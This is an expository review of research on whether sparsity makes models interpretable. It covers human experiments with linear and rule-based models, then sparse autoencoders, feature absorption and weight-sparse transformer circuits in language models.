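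One likely reason better guesses did not lead to better price estimates is that the screen showed the model's prediction before people gave their own estimates, so anyone who had guessed the prediction badly could read it there. Being able to work out the prediction matters more when no computer is at hand, or when someone wants to know what the model would predict for other cases.

A pilot for the third experiment hinted at such a benefit. People priced each apartment, saw the model and its prediction, and revised their price before moving to the next one. Those with the visible two-feature model began to give initial prices close to the model's predictions before seeing them. They had probably learned how much each bathroom and square foot added to the model's prediction and applied this to new apartments.

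### Catching the model's mistakes

The two unusual apartments tested whether people notice when a model goes badly wrong. Adding $350,000 per bathroom gives sensible prices when extra bathrooms come with extra bedrooms, as they usually do, but not for a small apartment with several bathrooms. Apartment 11 had one bedroom and two bathrooms and sold for $649,000, but the models predicted about $1.2 million and $1.1 million. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues invented apartment 12, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. Both models predicted a price of $1.5 million for it.

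The researchers had expected people who could see the coefficients to catch these mistakes more easily. In the first two experiments, however, those people corrected the model's price for apartment 12 less than people with hidden coefficients did. In the first experiment, people with the visible two-feature model estimated $1.48 million on average, only $20,000 below the model's prediction. On apartment 11, people with any of the models made less accurate estimates than people with none, and seeing the coefficients made their estimates even less accurate.

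The effect of the number of features on these corrections is less clear. Tests of this effect for apartment 12 gave p-values of 0.29, 0.045 and 0.001 in the first three experiments. In the second experiment, people with the visible two-feature model again stayed closest to the mistaken price. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues judged that the number of features had no strong effect on people's ability to catch mistakes, and used only the two-feature model in their last experiment. That decision looks premature given the last two p-values. Having fewer features did not reliably help people catch the mistakes, and may sometimes have made it harder.

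In the third experiment, people with visible coefficients corrected the model's mistakes about as well as people with hidden ones. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues proposed two reasons why this result differed from the earlier ones. The first was information overload. People who could see the coefficients may have paid less attention to the apartment and missed its odd combination of rooms. In the third experiment, everyone priced each apartment before any coefficients appeared, so they had more reason to notice. The second was anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. In the first two experiments, people set their final price with their guess of the model's prediction still on the screen. The people who understood the model best had guessed its inflated price most accurately, so they had the most misleading anchor.

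The fourth experiment, with 800 people, removed the guessing step, so participants could not anchor on an earlier guess. For the unusual apartments, half of the participants saw a red warning that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual and that they should take this into account. Without the warning, people with visible coefficients again corrected the model less than people with hidden ones, so anchoring on their own guesses cannot be the whole explanation. With the warning, people corrected the model more, and the difference between visible and hidden coefficients was no longer significant.

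This fits the overload account, because the warning pointed out what people had supposedly overlooked. But the display added only three numbers to the eight facts everyone saw, so "overload" may be too strong a word. People may also have trusted the inflated price because a sensible-looking formula produced it. The warning's effect can't fully separate these explanations, since the warning also told people in effect to adjust their answers, and they may have complied regardless of why they hadn't adjusted them before. If three extra numbers are enough to distract people, making a model sparser will not solve the problem.

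*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* recommends other remedies, such as warning people about unusual cases, asking for their own estimate first, and hiding the coefficients until someone asks for them. The fourth experiment tested only the warning.

The design has other limits. People with the two-feature model could see six facts that it ignored, and may have distrusted it for that reason, although those facts would have added almost nothing to its accuracy. The eight-feature model gave a negative weight to the total number of rooms, which could look like an error. The experiments also compared only two and eight features, both fewer than the ten that LIME's software shows by default, so the results provide little evidence on whether a model with eight features is easier to use than one with eighty.

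### The limit of seven items

The limit of seven items that Wachter and colleagues cited in favour of short counterfactuals comes from a 1956 review by the psychologist George Miller. The review discussed two kinds of experiment. In one, people heard a tone and had to identify it from a set they knew. They did this well with a handful of tones but made more and more mistakes as the set grew beyond about six. In the other, people heard a list of digits or words once and repeated it in order, typically managing about seven items. Miller suspected that the similarity between the two numbers was a coincidence.

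He also argued that the memory limit applies to chunks, which are units a person already knows. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with the letters CIAFBINSA, which are nine items to someone who sees only letters but three to someone who recognises CIA, FBI and NSA. In a 2001 review, the psychologist Nelson Cowan lowered the estimate to about four chunks when people cannot rehearse the items or group them into larger units.

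Neither number directly gives a maximum number of features. An estate agent may take in "one bedroom, three bathrooms" as a single oddity, while a newcomer sees two unrelated facts. More importantly, people in the memory experiments could not look at the list again, but people reading an explanation can. The participants who guessed the apartment model's output could see all the coefficients. Someone who works through such a model one term at a time only has to remember the running total and the current term, whether the model has two features or eight.

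Longer calculations can also go wrong simply because they have more steps. The two-feature model has three terms, including the fixed subtraction, and the eight-feature model has nine. If a person makes a mistake on 5% of terms, they will make at least one mistake 14% of the time with three terms and 37% of the time with nine. Each added feature would make a mistake slightly more likely, without a sudden collapse in accuracy at the fifth or eighth. People may also give up on the arithmetic and guess. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attributed the missed mistakes to overload, meaning that a crowded display draws attention away from some of the items on it, and did not rely on the memory limit.

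Memory matters when someone has to use a model without looking at it, as a doctor does when she adds up a CHADS₂ score at the bedside. But she has learned the items by repetition, and experiments on lists that people hear once do not measure how many items a person can learn that way.

### Which kinds of length slow people down

Lage and colleagues separately measured how much several kinds of length made explanations harder to use. Their explanations were sets of if-then rules that linked, for example, the weather and an alien's mood to the foods the alien would like. A parallel version linked symptoms to medicines. Because the rules were about aliens, nobody could answer from prior knowledge. The researchers wrote the rules by hand to control their length exactly.

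Lage and colleagues ran six experiments, each with 150 people from Mechanical Turk. Participants answered three kinds of question. They predicted what the system would recommend, checked whether a given recommendation agreed with the rules, or decided whether changing one input would affect the answer. The researchers told them to put accuracy first and speed second. The table gives the average increase in the time people took to answer correctly, with a range covering the two settings.

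| What varied | Values tested | Extra time for each addition |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rules | 2, 5 or 10 | 1.0 to 1.2 seconds |
| Alternatives in each rule's output | 2 or 5 | 1.6 to 2.4 seconds |
| New concepts | 1, 3 or 5 | About 6 seconds |
| Times each input condition appears | 2, 3, 4 or 5 | 0.9 to 1.9 seconds, not significant |

A new concept is a combination of conditions that several rules share, such as "sunny and calm". Going from one new concept to five added about 24 seconds, while going from two rules to ten added only 8 to 9 seconds. After correcting for multiple tests, the number of new concepts had a significant effect in both settings, but the number of rules did in only one. People also rated explanations with more rules or more new concepts as harder to use.

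Lage and colleagues found that people were 8 to 13 seconds slower when each shared combination had a name that the rules could refer to, perhaps because people had to look up each definition. The researchers had expected people to be faster with the names, which make the rules themselves shorter. An algorithm that penalizes the length of rules could therefore make an explanation slower to use if it shortens the rules by inventing new terms.

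None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy, even with ten rules. This is hard to reconcile with a strict limit of seven items, although it doesn't prove that long explanations are harmless. The instructions encouraged people to take more time rather than make more mistakes. Lage and colleagues also analysed only 367 of the 900 people they recruited, excluding the rest mostly for failing the practice questions. This was a reasonable way to exclude people who were clicking at random, but it probably also excluded many who found the rules hard to follow. Shorter explanations might have improved their accuracy too.

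The kind of question mattered more than the number of rules. In the experiments on length, people took 14 to 21 seconds longer to decide whether changing one input would affect the answer than to predict the output, and they made more mistakes. People may find a small model easy to apply to one case but still be unsure what would change the result.

### Longer rules can be more convincing

People may also judge an explanation by whether it seems believable. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, distinguish this from being able to apply a rule correctly. Their example is a pair of rules for recognising poisonous mushrooms, neither of which makes an error on the data. One classifies a mushroom as poisonous if it has a foul smell, and covers 2,160 mushrooms. The other requires a white veil, closely spaced gills, no bruises,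 one ring and a silky stalk above the ring, and covers 2,192. The first is much quicker to use, but Fürnkranz and colleagues thought rules like the second looked more convincing because they describe the mushroom more fully.

The researchers showed participants pairs of rules, usually a short one and a longer one that covered about as many cases, and asked which was more plausible. Participants answered on a five-point scale from a strong preference for one rule to a strong preference for the other. The 158 pairs concerned mushrooms, traffic accidents in different countries, quality of life in cities, and film ratings. Across all their experiments, which also tested other influences on plausibility, the researchers collected 2,958 judgments from 390 online workers in the United States, Britain and Canada.

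The researchers found no evidence that people preferred shorter rules. In two of the four topics, people slightly preferred longer ones. The researchers had chosen topics that participants would understand but could not judge reliably, so the preference reflects how persuasive a rule sounds to a non-expert. It is not evidence that people would make better decisions with longer rules.

The preference for long rules may even reflect a mistake. Adding a condition to a rule can never make it apply to more cases. Yet people sometimes rate a detailed description as more probable than a general one that covers all the same cases, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. Fürnkranz and colleagues discuss this fallacy as a possible reason long rules appeal to people. If so, a company that wants customers to accept its decisions could add conditions that make its rules more persuasive but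 no more accurate.

Earlier studies of model size also reached different results depending on what they measured. Huysmans and colleagues (2011) found that people answered questions about larger models less accurately, more slowly and with less confidence. Allahyari and Lavesson (2011) asked 100 students which of two models they found more understandable, and the students sometimes favored the larger one. These results are compatible, because people can find a model more understandable and still make more mistakes when they use it.

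### What a short explanation leaves out

In the apartment experiments, the two-feature explanation was complete because the model used only two features. A short explanation of a complicated system has to omit or simplify something. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) studied the effects of omission and simplification on 17 people without a background in computer science. Each person listened to up to eight songs that a program had chosen for them and used printed explanations to work out why it chose them.

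The program first found 15 listeners with similar taste to decide which artists to consider. It then used 100 decision trees to choose songs by features such as tempo and loudness. Kulesza and colleagues prepared four versions of the explanations and gave each version to four or five people. They scored each person's understanding by subtracting the number of incorrect statements the person made about the program from the number of correct ones.

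| Explanation of the song choice | Similar listeners shown | Overview of the whole process | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample of the real trees | 15 | Yes | Three of the four best scores |
| Sample of the real trees | 5 | No | Among the worst |
| One tree that imitates them | 10 | No | Mostly low |
| One feature only | 15 | Yes | Second-best on average |

The researchers had expected the medium version, with its single imitation tree, to be the best compromise, and were surprised that the fullest version did best. People who received a complete account of the process, including those who saw only one feature for each song, also thought the explanations were more worth the effort. But the one-feature group trusted the explanations least and had the three lowest trust scores. One of them complained, "It says loudness again", and couldn't understand why the program never seemed to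 use anything else. The real program in fact used several features.

With so few participants, one unusually able person could change a group's result. The scoring also favours fuller explanations, because people who read more about the program can make more correct statements about it. Still, the results suggest that a one-feature list may be easy to read yet give people a worse picture of the system than a longer account.

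People may cope better with a long explanation if they receive it in stages. The 2026 study *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* compared summaries with detailed accounts of the data behind a model. Some participants received all the material at once, and others opened it step by step. Those who opened the detailed version in stages took in significantly more than those who read summaries, but reported similar mental effort. Those who received all the details at once were not consistently better at criticising the data than those who had only a summary. Participants found the summaries more comfortable to use, but this did not mean the summaries gave them enough information.

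This study varied the amount of detail about training data, not the number of features in a model, so it bears only indirectly on sparsity constraints. But it supports the suggestion by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues that a system could hide a model's details until someone asks for them. A designer could then show three features first and keep the rest in the model, available on request.

### Who benefits from fewer features

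The best-supported benefit of using fewer features is that people without special training can more accurately predict the output of a model whose workings they can see. Their guesses were far closer to the model's predictions when it used two features instead of eight. People who apply rules by hand can also expect to save some time with a shorter set of rules, but they save more if the rules avoid new terms. There is no comparable evidence that fewer features help people decide when to follow a model, make more accurate decisions with it, or notice its mistakes.

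Nearly all the participants in these experiments were online workers who used an unfamiliar system for a short time. A loan officer who works with the same eight-feature model every day might learn it so well that a two-feature model would no longer have an advantage. Specialists might also notice an odd case without being warned. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest studying experts and other kinds of model in future work.

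Visible coefficients did help the researchers find the model's worst fault, which was that it added $350,000 for every bathroom, whatever the size of the apartment. They used this to design apartments that the model would overprice. Many participants had the same coefficient on their screens and still accepted $1.5 million for a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. Unlike the participants, who were trying to price one apartment after another, the researchers were looking for cases where the model would fail.

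## Neural networks trained with few active units or few nonzero weights

The researchers could find the apartment model's worst fault because each coefficient belonged to a named feature, such as bathrooms. The numbers inside a language model have no such names. The model predicts the next token of a text by passing lists of numbers through a series of layers. Many of these numbers come from neurons, units that each take a weighted sum of their inputs and output a single number, called their activity. Most neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to many unrelated things, so a weight that connects two of them has no simple meaning.

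A common explanation for this is superposition, the theory that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. In this theory, each concept corresponds to a direction, meaning a particular pattern of activity across many neurons, and these directions overlap slightly. The overlaps do little harm as long as only a few concepts are present at once. If the theory is right, a sparsity constraint could help separate the concepts. Some researchers limit how many units are active on each token, and others limit how many weights are nonzero.

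### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites the activity of one layer of a trained language model. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, this activity is a list of 2,304 numbers for each token. The autoencoder might have 65,536 units, each with its own direction, also a list of 2,304 numbers. An encoder calculates how active each unit should be and sets any negative result to zero. A decoder then multiplies each unit's direction by that unit's activity and adds up the results. The sum should be close to the original list.

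The autoencoder has so many directions available that many different combinations would reproduce the list equally well. A sparsity constraint makes it use only a few. The older method adds an L1 penalty on the activities to the squared error. The newer top-k method keeps the k most active units on each token and sets the rest to zero.

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 200 autoencoders of seven types. The type with the plain L1 penalty reproduced the language model's behaviour worst. One likely reason is that the penalty shrinks the activities it keeps, as the lasso shrinks coefficients.

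The result is similar to decision sparsity. A reader might need to look at only 50 units to account for the layer's activity on one token, but the whole dictionary is far larger than the layer it describes. The language model itself doesn't change, so its weights stay dense.

### What automated interpretability scores measure

Nobody can inspect 65,536 units by hand, so researchers use a language model as a judge. The judge reads passages that activate a unit and writes a short description, such as "words for loud sounds". It then uses only this description to predict which new passages activate the unit. The score is the share of correct predictions. When half of the new passages activate the unit, guessing scores 0.5.

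Sparser autoencoders often score higher on interpretability. In *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability*, Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) found that two kinds of top-k autoencoder tended to score lower with 128 active units than with 32. They trained another autoencoder to reconstruct a network's activity well from its single most active unit, from its top two, and so on up to 128. This autoencoder scored almost the same with 128 active units as with 32, so part of the apparent benefit of fewer active units may come from the training method.

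Sparsity also has drawbacks. Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders with more active units reproduced the layer more faithfully and did better on some tests of whether separate concepts have separate units. They suggest 50 to 150 active units per token as a reasonable compromise. They also point out that an autoencoder with an unlimited dictionary could in theory reproduce everything perfectly with one active unit at a time. It would store a separate unit for every pattern of activity, so a reader could learn nothing from the units about how the patterns relate.

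The score measures whether a short description predicts when a unit is active, not what the unit contributes to the model's output. It also involves no human participants, so it can't replace experiments like those on apartment prices. Balagansky and colleagues call such scores proxies for human judgement and say user studies are still necessary.

### Feature absorption

Sparsity can also produce units that look easy to interpret but are misleading. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied a unit in an autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B that was active on words starting with S. It seemed to detect these words reliably, but it did not activate on "short". Another unit, which responded specifically to "short", had absorbed the information about the first letter.

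They reproduced the problem in a small artificial dataset. A general feature was present in 25% of the inputs, and a specific feature was present in 5%, always together with the general one. The two features had perpendicular directions of length 1. The autoencoder learned a unit for the two features combined and switched off the general unit whenever the combined unit was active. The natural solution would have been one unit for each feature, with both units active when both features were present.

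The table shows why, for inputs that contain both features. Both solutions reproduce the input perfectly.

| Solution | Active units | L1 norm of the activities |
|---|---|---|
| One unit for each feature | 2 | 2.00 |
| One unit for the combination | 1 | 1.41 |

The combined direction has length √2, but the autoencoder keeps every unit's direction at length 1, so the unit needs an activity of √2, or about 1.41. Absorption therefore lowers the L1 penalty. It also helps under a top-k limit, because it frees a place for another unit. When Chanin and colleagues made the features independent, the autoencoder recovered each one correctly. The problem arises when one feature implies another, as "short" implies "starts with S".

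In the real model, the unit for "short" contained about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as the main unit, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount. Deleting this unit made the model much less able to name the word's first letter. When the researchers removed the "starts with S" part from the unit's direction before deleting it, the deletion no longer had a significant effect.

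Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, and more of it in those with fewer active units or larger dictionaries. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, because it counts only cases where the main unit is completely inactive and a single other unit activates in its place.

This matters most to someone who uses a unit to detect something, such as signs of deception. The unit's activity may be good evidence that the concept is present, but its inactivity is weak evidence that the concept is absent. The automated score would hardly reveal the problem, because a judge given the description "words starting with S" would be right on nearly every test passage. The passages that activate the unit fit the description, and few of the others would happen to contain "short".

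A more familiar problem is splitting, in which a general concept breaks into several narrow ones. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a unit for punctuation that splits into units for commas, full stops and question marks, with none left for punctuation in general. This may be harmless if all the parts are easy to find. Absorption is harder to notice because the general unit still exists and looks correct.

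Some newer designs reduce absorption. Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn concepts at several levels of generality at once, had the least absorption in a comparison by Karvonen and colleagues, although they reproduced the layer slightly less accurately than the best alternatives. An autoencoder can therefore have more dependable units despite scoring worse on the usual measure, which is accuracy at a given number of active units.

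### Whether interpretable units are more useful

One use of these units is steering, which means adding a unit's direction to the layer's activity while the model writes. Adding the direction of a unit for cake, for example, should make the model write about cake. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 autoencoders on three language models and tested whether those with higher interpretability scores also steered better. A language model gave each steered text three ratings from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the user's instruction and reading fluently. The steering score combined these ratings and was zero if any of them was zero.

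A pairwise comparison of the autoencoders gave a Kendall's tau of 0.30 between their rankings for interpretability and steering, where 1 means complete agreement, 0 no relation and −1 complete disagreement. Excluding ties, the more interpretable autoencoder in a pair was also better at steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

| Active units per token | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
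| 50 | 0.54 |
| 80 | 0.35 |
| 160 | 0.18 |
| 320 | 0.18 |
| 520 | −0.22 |
| 820 | −0.05 |

Interpretability was most informative among the sparsest autoencoders. But each row covers only 15 autoencoders, and only the first row's value clearly differs from zero.

To find the best units for steering, Wang and colleagues then selected those that most changed the model's confidence in its next token. This at least roughly doubled the steering scores, for example from 0.133 to 0.328 on Gemma-2-2B. An autoencoder's interpretability did not predict how much it gained from this selection (tau of −0.07, consistent with zero). They conclude that the gap between interpretability and usefulness widens among the most effective units.

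The measurement doesn't fully support that conclusion, because it expresses the gain as a percentage of the autoencoder's original score. An autoencoder that rises from 0.10 to 0.30 gains 200%, while one that rises from 0.20 to 0.40 gains 100% but still steers better. The more interpretable autoencoders could therefore have stayed ahead after selection without showing larger gains. Still, the weak overall relation is a good reason not to treat a high interpretability score as evidence that a unit will be useful.

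It is also unclear how often autoencoders are necessary. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a language model's ordinary neurons give as sparse a description of its computations as autoencoder units do.

### Keeping most weights at zero

Even with a perfect set of units, the connections between them would be hard to interpret. According to an article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, features have to share a limited number of channels, so two features that never interact in real text can still appear to have a strong connection. Researchers call these misleading connections interference weights.

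In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained language models in which nearly all the weights are zero. The models were transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, and every layer reads from this list and adds to it. The positions in the list are called residual channels. Some layers contain neurons, which process one token at a time, and others contain attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones.

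After every training step, the procedure enforces a hard limit on the number of nonzero weights by keeping those with the largest absolute values in each matrix and resetting the rest to zero. The optimiser still calculates updates for the zeroed weights, so a weight can return if an update makes it large enough to displace another. The limit starts loose and usually tightens over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Gao and colleagues also tested a smooth penalty that approximates the L0 count, but it gave slightly worse predictions at every level of sparsity.

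They also allowed only a quarter of the activities to be nonzero at most points in the network, and added one dense table of how likely each token is to follow any given token. The models have a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, so the table has about 4.2 million entries. Each entry is easy to interpret, and without the table the sparse weights would have to store the same information.

### Cutting out a circuit

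A circuit is the part of a network that performs a particular task. Gao and colleagues trained their models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it.

To find the circuit for a task, the researchers divided the network into nodes, such as single neurons and the points where a layer reads from or writes to a channel. They gave each node a switch and trained the switches to minimise the errors on the task plus a penalty for each node left on. Switching a node off fixed its activity at its average over the training data (mean ablation). They looked for the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15, equivalent to giving the right token a probability of about 86%. They measured a circuit's size by counting the edges, or nonzero weights, between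 the remaining nodes.

The network could still do a task when everything outside the circuit for that task was switched off, but it did the task very badly when only the circuit was switched off.

On average, circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than circuits in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Part of this difference may come from measuring size in edges. The procedure removes nodes, not individual edges, so if ten neurons in a dense network read from the same ten channels, the circuit has 100 edges, even if some of the weights are tiny. Most of those edges wouldn't exist in a sparse network. The difference still matters, because anyone trying to understand the dense circuit would have to account for all 100 weights. A later replication that counted nodes also found smaller circuits in sparse models on two of its three tasks, with a weaker result on the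 third.

### Two circuits explained by hand

The circuit for closing quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It works in two steps:

1. One neuron becomes active on any opening quotation mark. Another is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one.
2. An attention head uses the first neuron to locate the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the text. A positive value makes the network predict a double closing mark, and a negative value a single one.

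The parts that do this have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues are therefore optimistic that someone could have understood the circuit without already knowing the task.

Another circuit determines whether the network closes a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is nested inside another. One attention head averages a signal for open brackets over all the tokens so far, and another head checks whether this average is above a threshold.

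This method should fail on long lists. Suppose the threshold is 0.07. After 20 tokens, two open brackets give an average of 0.10, and the network correctly predicts two closing brackets. After 40 tokens, the same two brackets give an average of 0.05, so the network should wrongly predict one. Gao and colleagues found this kind of mistake in the complete network and in dense models of similar ability. They could cause the opposite mistake by putting an unmatched open bracket in a comment before a simple list.

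These predictions are better evidence of understanding than the circuit's size, because they concern new inputs and the whole network. But the simplified diagram of this circuit shows only 7 nodes and 4 edges. The circuit's channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and components omitted from the explanation have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues expected the circuit to be hard to trace without examples of the task.

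They chose three circuits that looked simple and explained them by hand, spending about a day of a researcher's time on each. They state that "circuit size is only a proxy for interpretability", and another of their measurements supports this caution. They tested whether the nodes in a circuit still worked if each could take only two values, which would make them easier to describe as on or off. The results were noisy, but models with more nonzero weights generally did better, although their circuits were larger.

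### The cost in capability and compute

Setting more weights to zero while keeping the total number of weights fixed made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the network larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights made the circuits smaller and the predictions better, because there were more possible positions for those weights. More training data improved the predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

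Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Graphics processors are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers. On an Nvidia H100, the circuits designed for this are about 16 times as fast as the rest of the chip, but they can't take advantage of sparsity when the nonzero weights are scattered through a matrix. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* calls weight sparsity a straightforward way to rule out interference weights, but "at a terrible cost" in training.

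Gao and colleagues could not keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they do not expect the method to produce a competitive model. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, size and cost were still obstacles in November 2026.

Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the two together with "bridges" that translate activity between them. They then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated this change into the dense model, which became much more likely to predict the other mark. A similar test on another task had a weaker effect, and the researchers call these results preliminary.

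### Whether the circuits show what the network does

A small circuit can perform a task differently from the full network. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the experiment with models trained on simple stories. Drori first used the method to find a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the network had to continue a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The network had no reason to have learned this, yet a circuit of about 30 nodes was right more than 95% of the time, compared with about 10 nodes for the real task of choosing "he" or "she". Switching off the right combination of nodes can apparently create an ability the network did not have.

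Drori also found nodes whose role in a circuit differed from their role in the full network. In one circuit, a node's activity depended on whether the first person mentioned in the sentence was a man or a woman. In the full network, the same node's activity at the end of the sentence did not depend on this.

Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which should continue with "him". All the sentences used to find the circuit named one man and one woman, so a circuit could succeed either by using the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. Only the first method works on new sentences with two men or two women. The full network got 81% of these right, so it must have relied largely on the first method. Drori ran the search 100 times with different random starting points, and 77 runs found a circuit that did well on the original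 sentences. Many of these circuits failed almost completely on the new sentences.

These results don't apply directly to the circuits that Gao and colleagues found. Drori set the activity of each unused node to zero instead of its average because this gave smaller circuits, but later wrote that averages might have been more faithful. With averages, the circuit for choosing "he" or "she" needed about 100 nodes. But Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits would not fully pass a stricter test that replaces each unused node's activity with values from other texts.

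Drori blames the circuit-finding method, not sparse training itself. Researchers who reward a method only for small circuits and low error may get explanations that are short and readable but wrong. The necessity test doesn't rule this out, because a node can be essential to the full network and still play a different role there than it does in the circuit.

### Explaining single weights

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026), Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim studied individual weights instead of circuits. They set one weight at a time to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote up to 100 short computer functions, each a guess at when the weight matters. For one weight in the code model from Gao and colleagues, the function only checked whether the current word was "import" or "from".

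To score a function, they deleted the weight everywhere except where the function predicted it mattered, then deleted it only there. Suppose deleting the weight everywhere raises the loss by 10 units. If restoring it where the function applies removes 9 of these, the function recovers 90% of the effect. If restoring it everywhere else removes 2, the function has missed 20%. The score is the lower of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, which is 0.8. A weight needed a function that scored at least 0.75 and applied to at most half of the text. The limit on how much text the function could cover excluded functions that apply everywhere.

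The table gives the share of nonzero weights that passed on the text used to write the functions, and the share that passed reliably across ten new samples of text.

| Model | Same text | New text, reliably |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 0.4% |

Even the dense models seem to have a fair number of interpretable weights when tested on the same text, but almost none of these weights passed reliably on new text. When a language model writes 100 candidate functions, one will sometimes fit by accident.

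In the sparse models, roughly a quarter of the weights with a large effect on the loss passed reliably. Dense models had hardly any weights with effects that large, because they spread the same work over many more weights. Some of the gap could therefore exist because small effects are harder to measure, but the sparse models still did better when Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim compared weights with effects of similar size.

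About three quarters of the high-impact weights still had no reliable explanation. Some may have one that a short function can't express, such as "this phrase refers to a person". The percentages also depend on which language model writes the functions. They varied by up to about 30 percentage points across four such models, although the models being explained stayed in the same order. Most importantly, a function that passes describes when a weight matters, such as on "import", but not what the weight computes there.

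### Few active neurons by design

In *Sparse Transformer* (October 2026), Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina applied a top-k limit to a language model's own neurons and kept its weights dense. They trained a five-layer model on short children's stories. Each layer had 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active could pass on a value for any given token.

They then calculated automated interpretability scores for 100 randomly chosen neurons from this model and from dense models. The judge received 20 new passages for each neuron, half of which activated that neuron.

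| Model | Neurons per layer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Eight active neurons | 8,192 | 0.866 |
| Dense, equal width | 8,192 | 0.667 |
| Dense, equal loss | 1,024 | 0.605 |
| Dense, smallest | 256 | 0.565 |

On average, the judge classified about 17 of the 20 passages correctly for the sparse model and 13 for the dense model of equal width, compared with 10 expected from guessing. Because the two models were equally wide, the number of neurons probably doesn't explain the improvement. However, the sparse model needed eight times as many neurons as a dense model to predict text equally well. Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models of different widths and sparsity levels, and estimated that cutting the active neurons from 64 to 8 requires about 2.3 times the width to keep the loss the same.

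The model also had small circuits. Eleven neurons were enough for it to give "eat" 95% of its original probability as the next word after "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to". For 14 of 15 other prompts, the researchers found circuits at least that faithful with no more than 50 neurons, and the median was 12. Each of these circuits explains one prediction, whereas Gao and colleagues' circuits cover every example of a task. The researchers also set the other neurons to zero, as Drori did, so similar doubts about faithfulness apply.

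Korznikov and colleagues knew the sparse model's actual neurons, so they could check whether a sparse autoencoder would find them. They gave the autoencoder the right number of units and the right limit on active units, and trained it on the output of one layer. They then compared each neuron's direction with the closest one in the autoencoder, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The average was 0.465. Random directions would reach about 0.24, because each neuron is matched with the closest of 8,192 directions. A transcoder, a similar network that learns to predict the layer's output from its input, reached 0.709. The autoencoder reproduced the layer's output fairly accurately and satisfied the same sparsity constraint as the real neurons, yet most of its units were only loosely related to those neurons.

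## Whether a small number of parameters amounts to simplicity

Researchers who impose sparsity constraints rarely spell out why a short explanation should count as a simple one. Most of them seem to rely on an argument like this:

1. People can use an explanation only if it is within their limits.
2. The number of nonzero parameters measures how much an explanation demands of them.
3. A sparsity constraint keeps this number small, so it produces a simple explanation.
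4. A simple explanation gives people understanding.

According to *The Price of Interpretability* (2019), the interpretability of a linear model "often comes down to sparsity". *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) measures a linear model's complexity by both the number and the magnitude of its nonzero parameters. Including magnitude is questionable, because recording height in centimetres instead of metres divides its coefficient by 100 without changing the model's predictions. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) lists the belief that simpler models are more interpretable among the assumptions that researchers often make without testing.

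Hardly anyone disputes that people can follow only so much of a model. Watson and Floridi imagine someone who asks why a neural network labelled a photograph "cat" and receives the network's complete formula, with about a hundred layers of a million parameters each. The answer is accurate, because it is the network itself, but nobody could use it to work out what the network would do with another photograph. The exact limit is harder to establish, and research on memory does not supply a fixed number of features. Lipton concedes in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that a "reasonable" time for working through a model is subjective, but argues that human capacity is so small that the disagreement can span only several orders of magnitude. Within that range, people can still disagree about whether the limit is closer to 5 coefficients or 500.

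### What a parameter count measures

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that a theory is simpler if it has fewer free parameters, meaning numbers that must be set from the data. A straight line has two, its slope and its height, so it can pass through any two points, but a third can refute it. A parabola has three, so it takes a fourth point to refute it. Popper valued simple theories because they are easier to refute.

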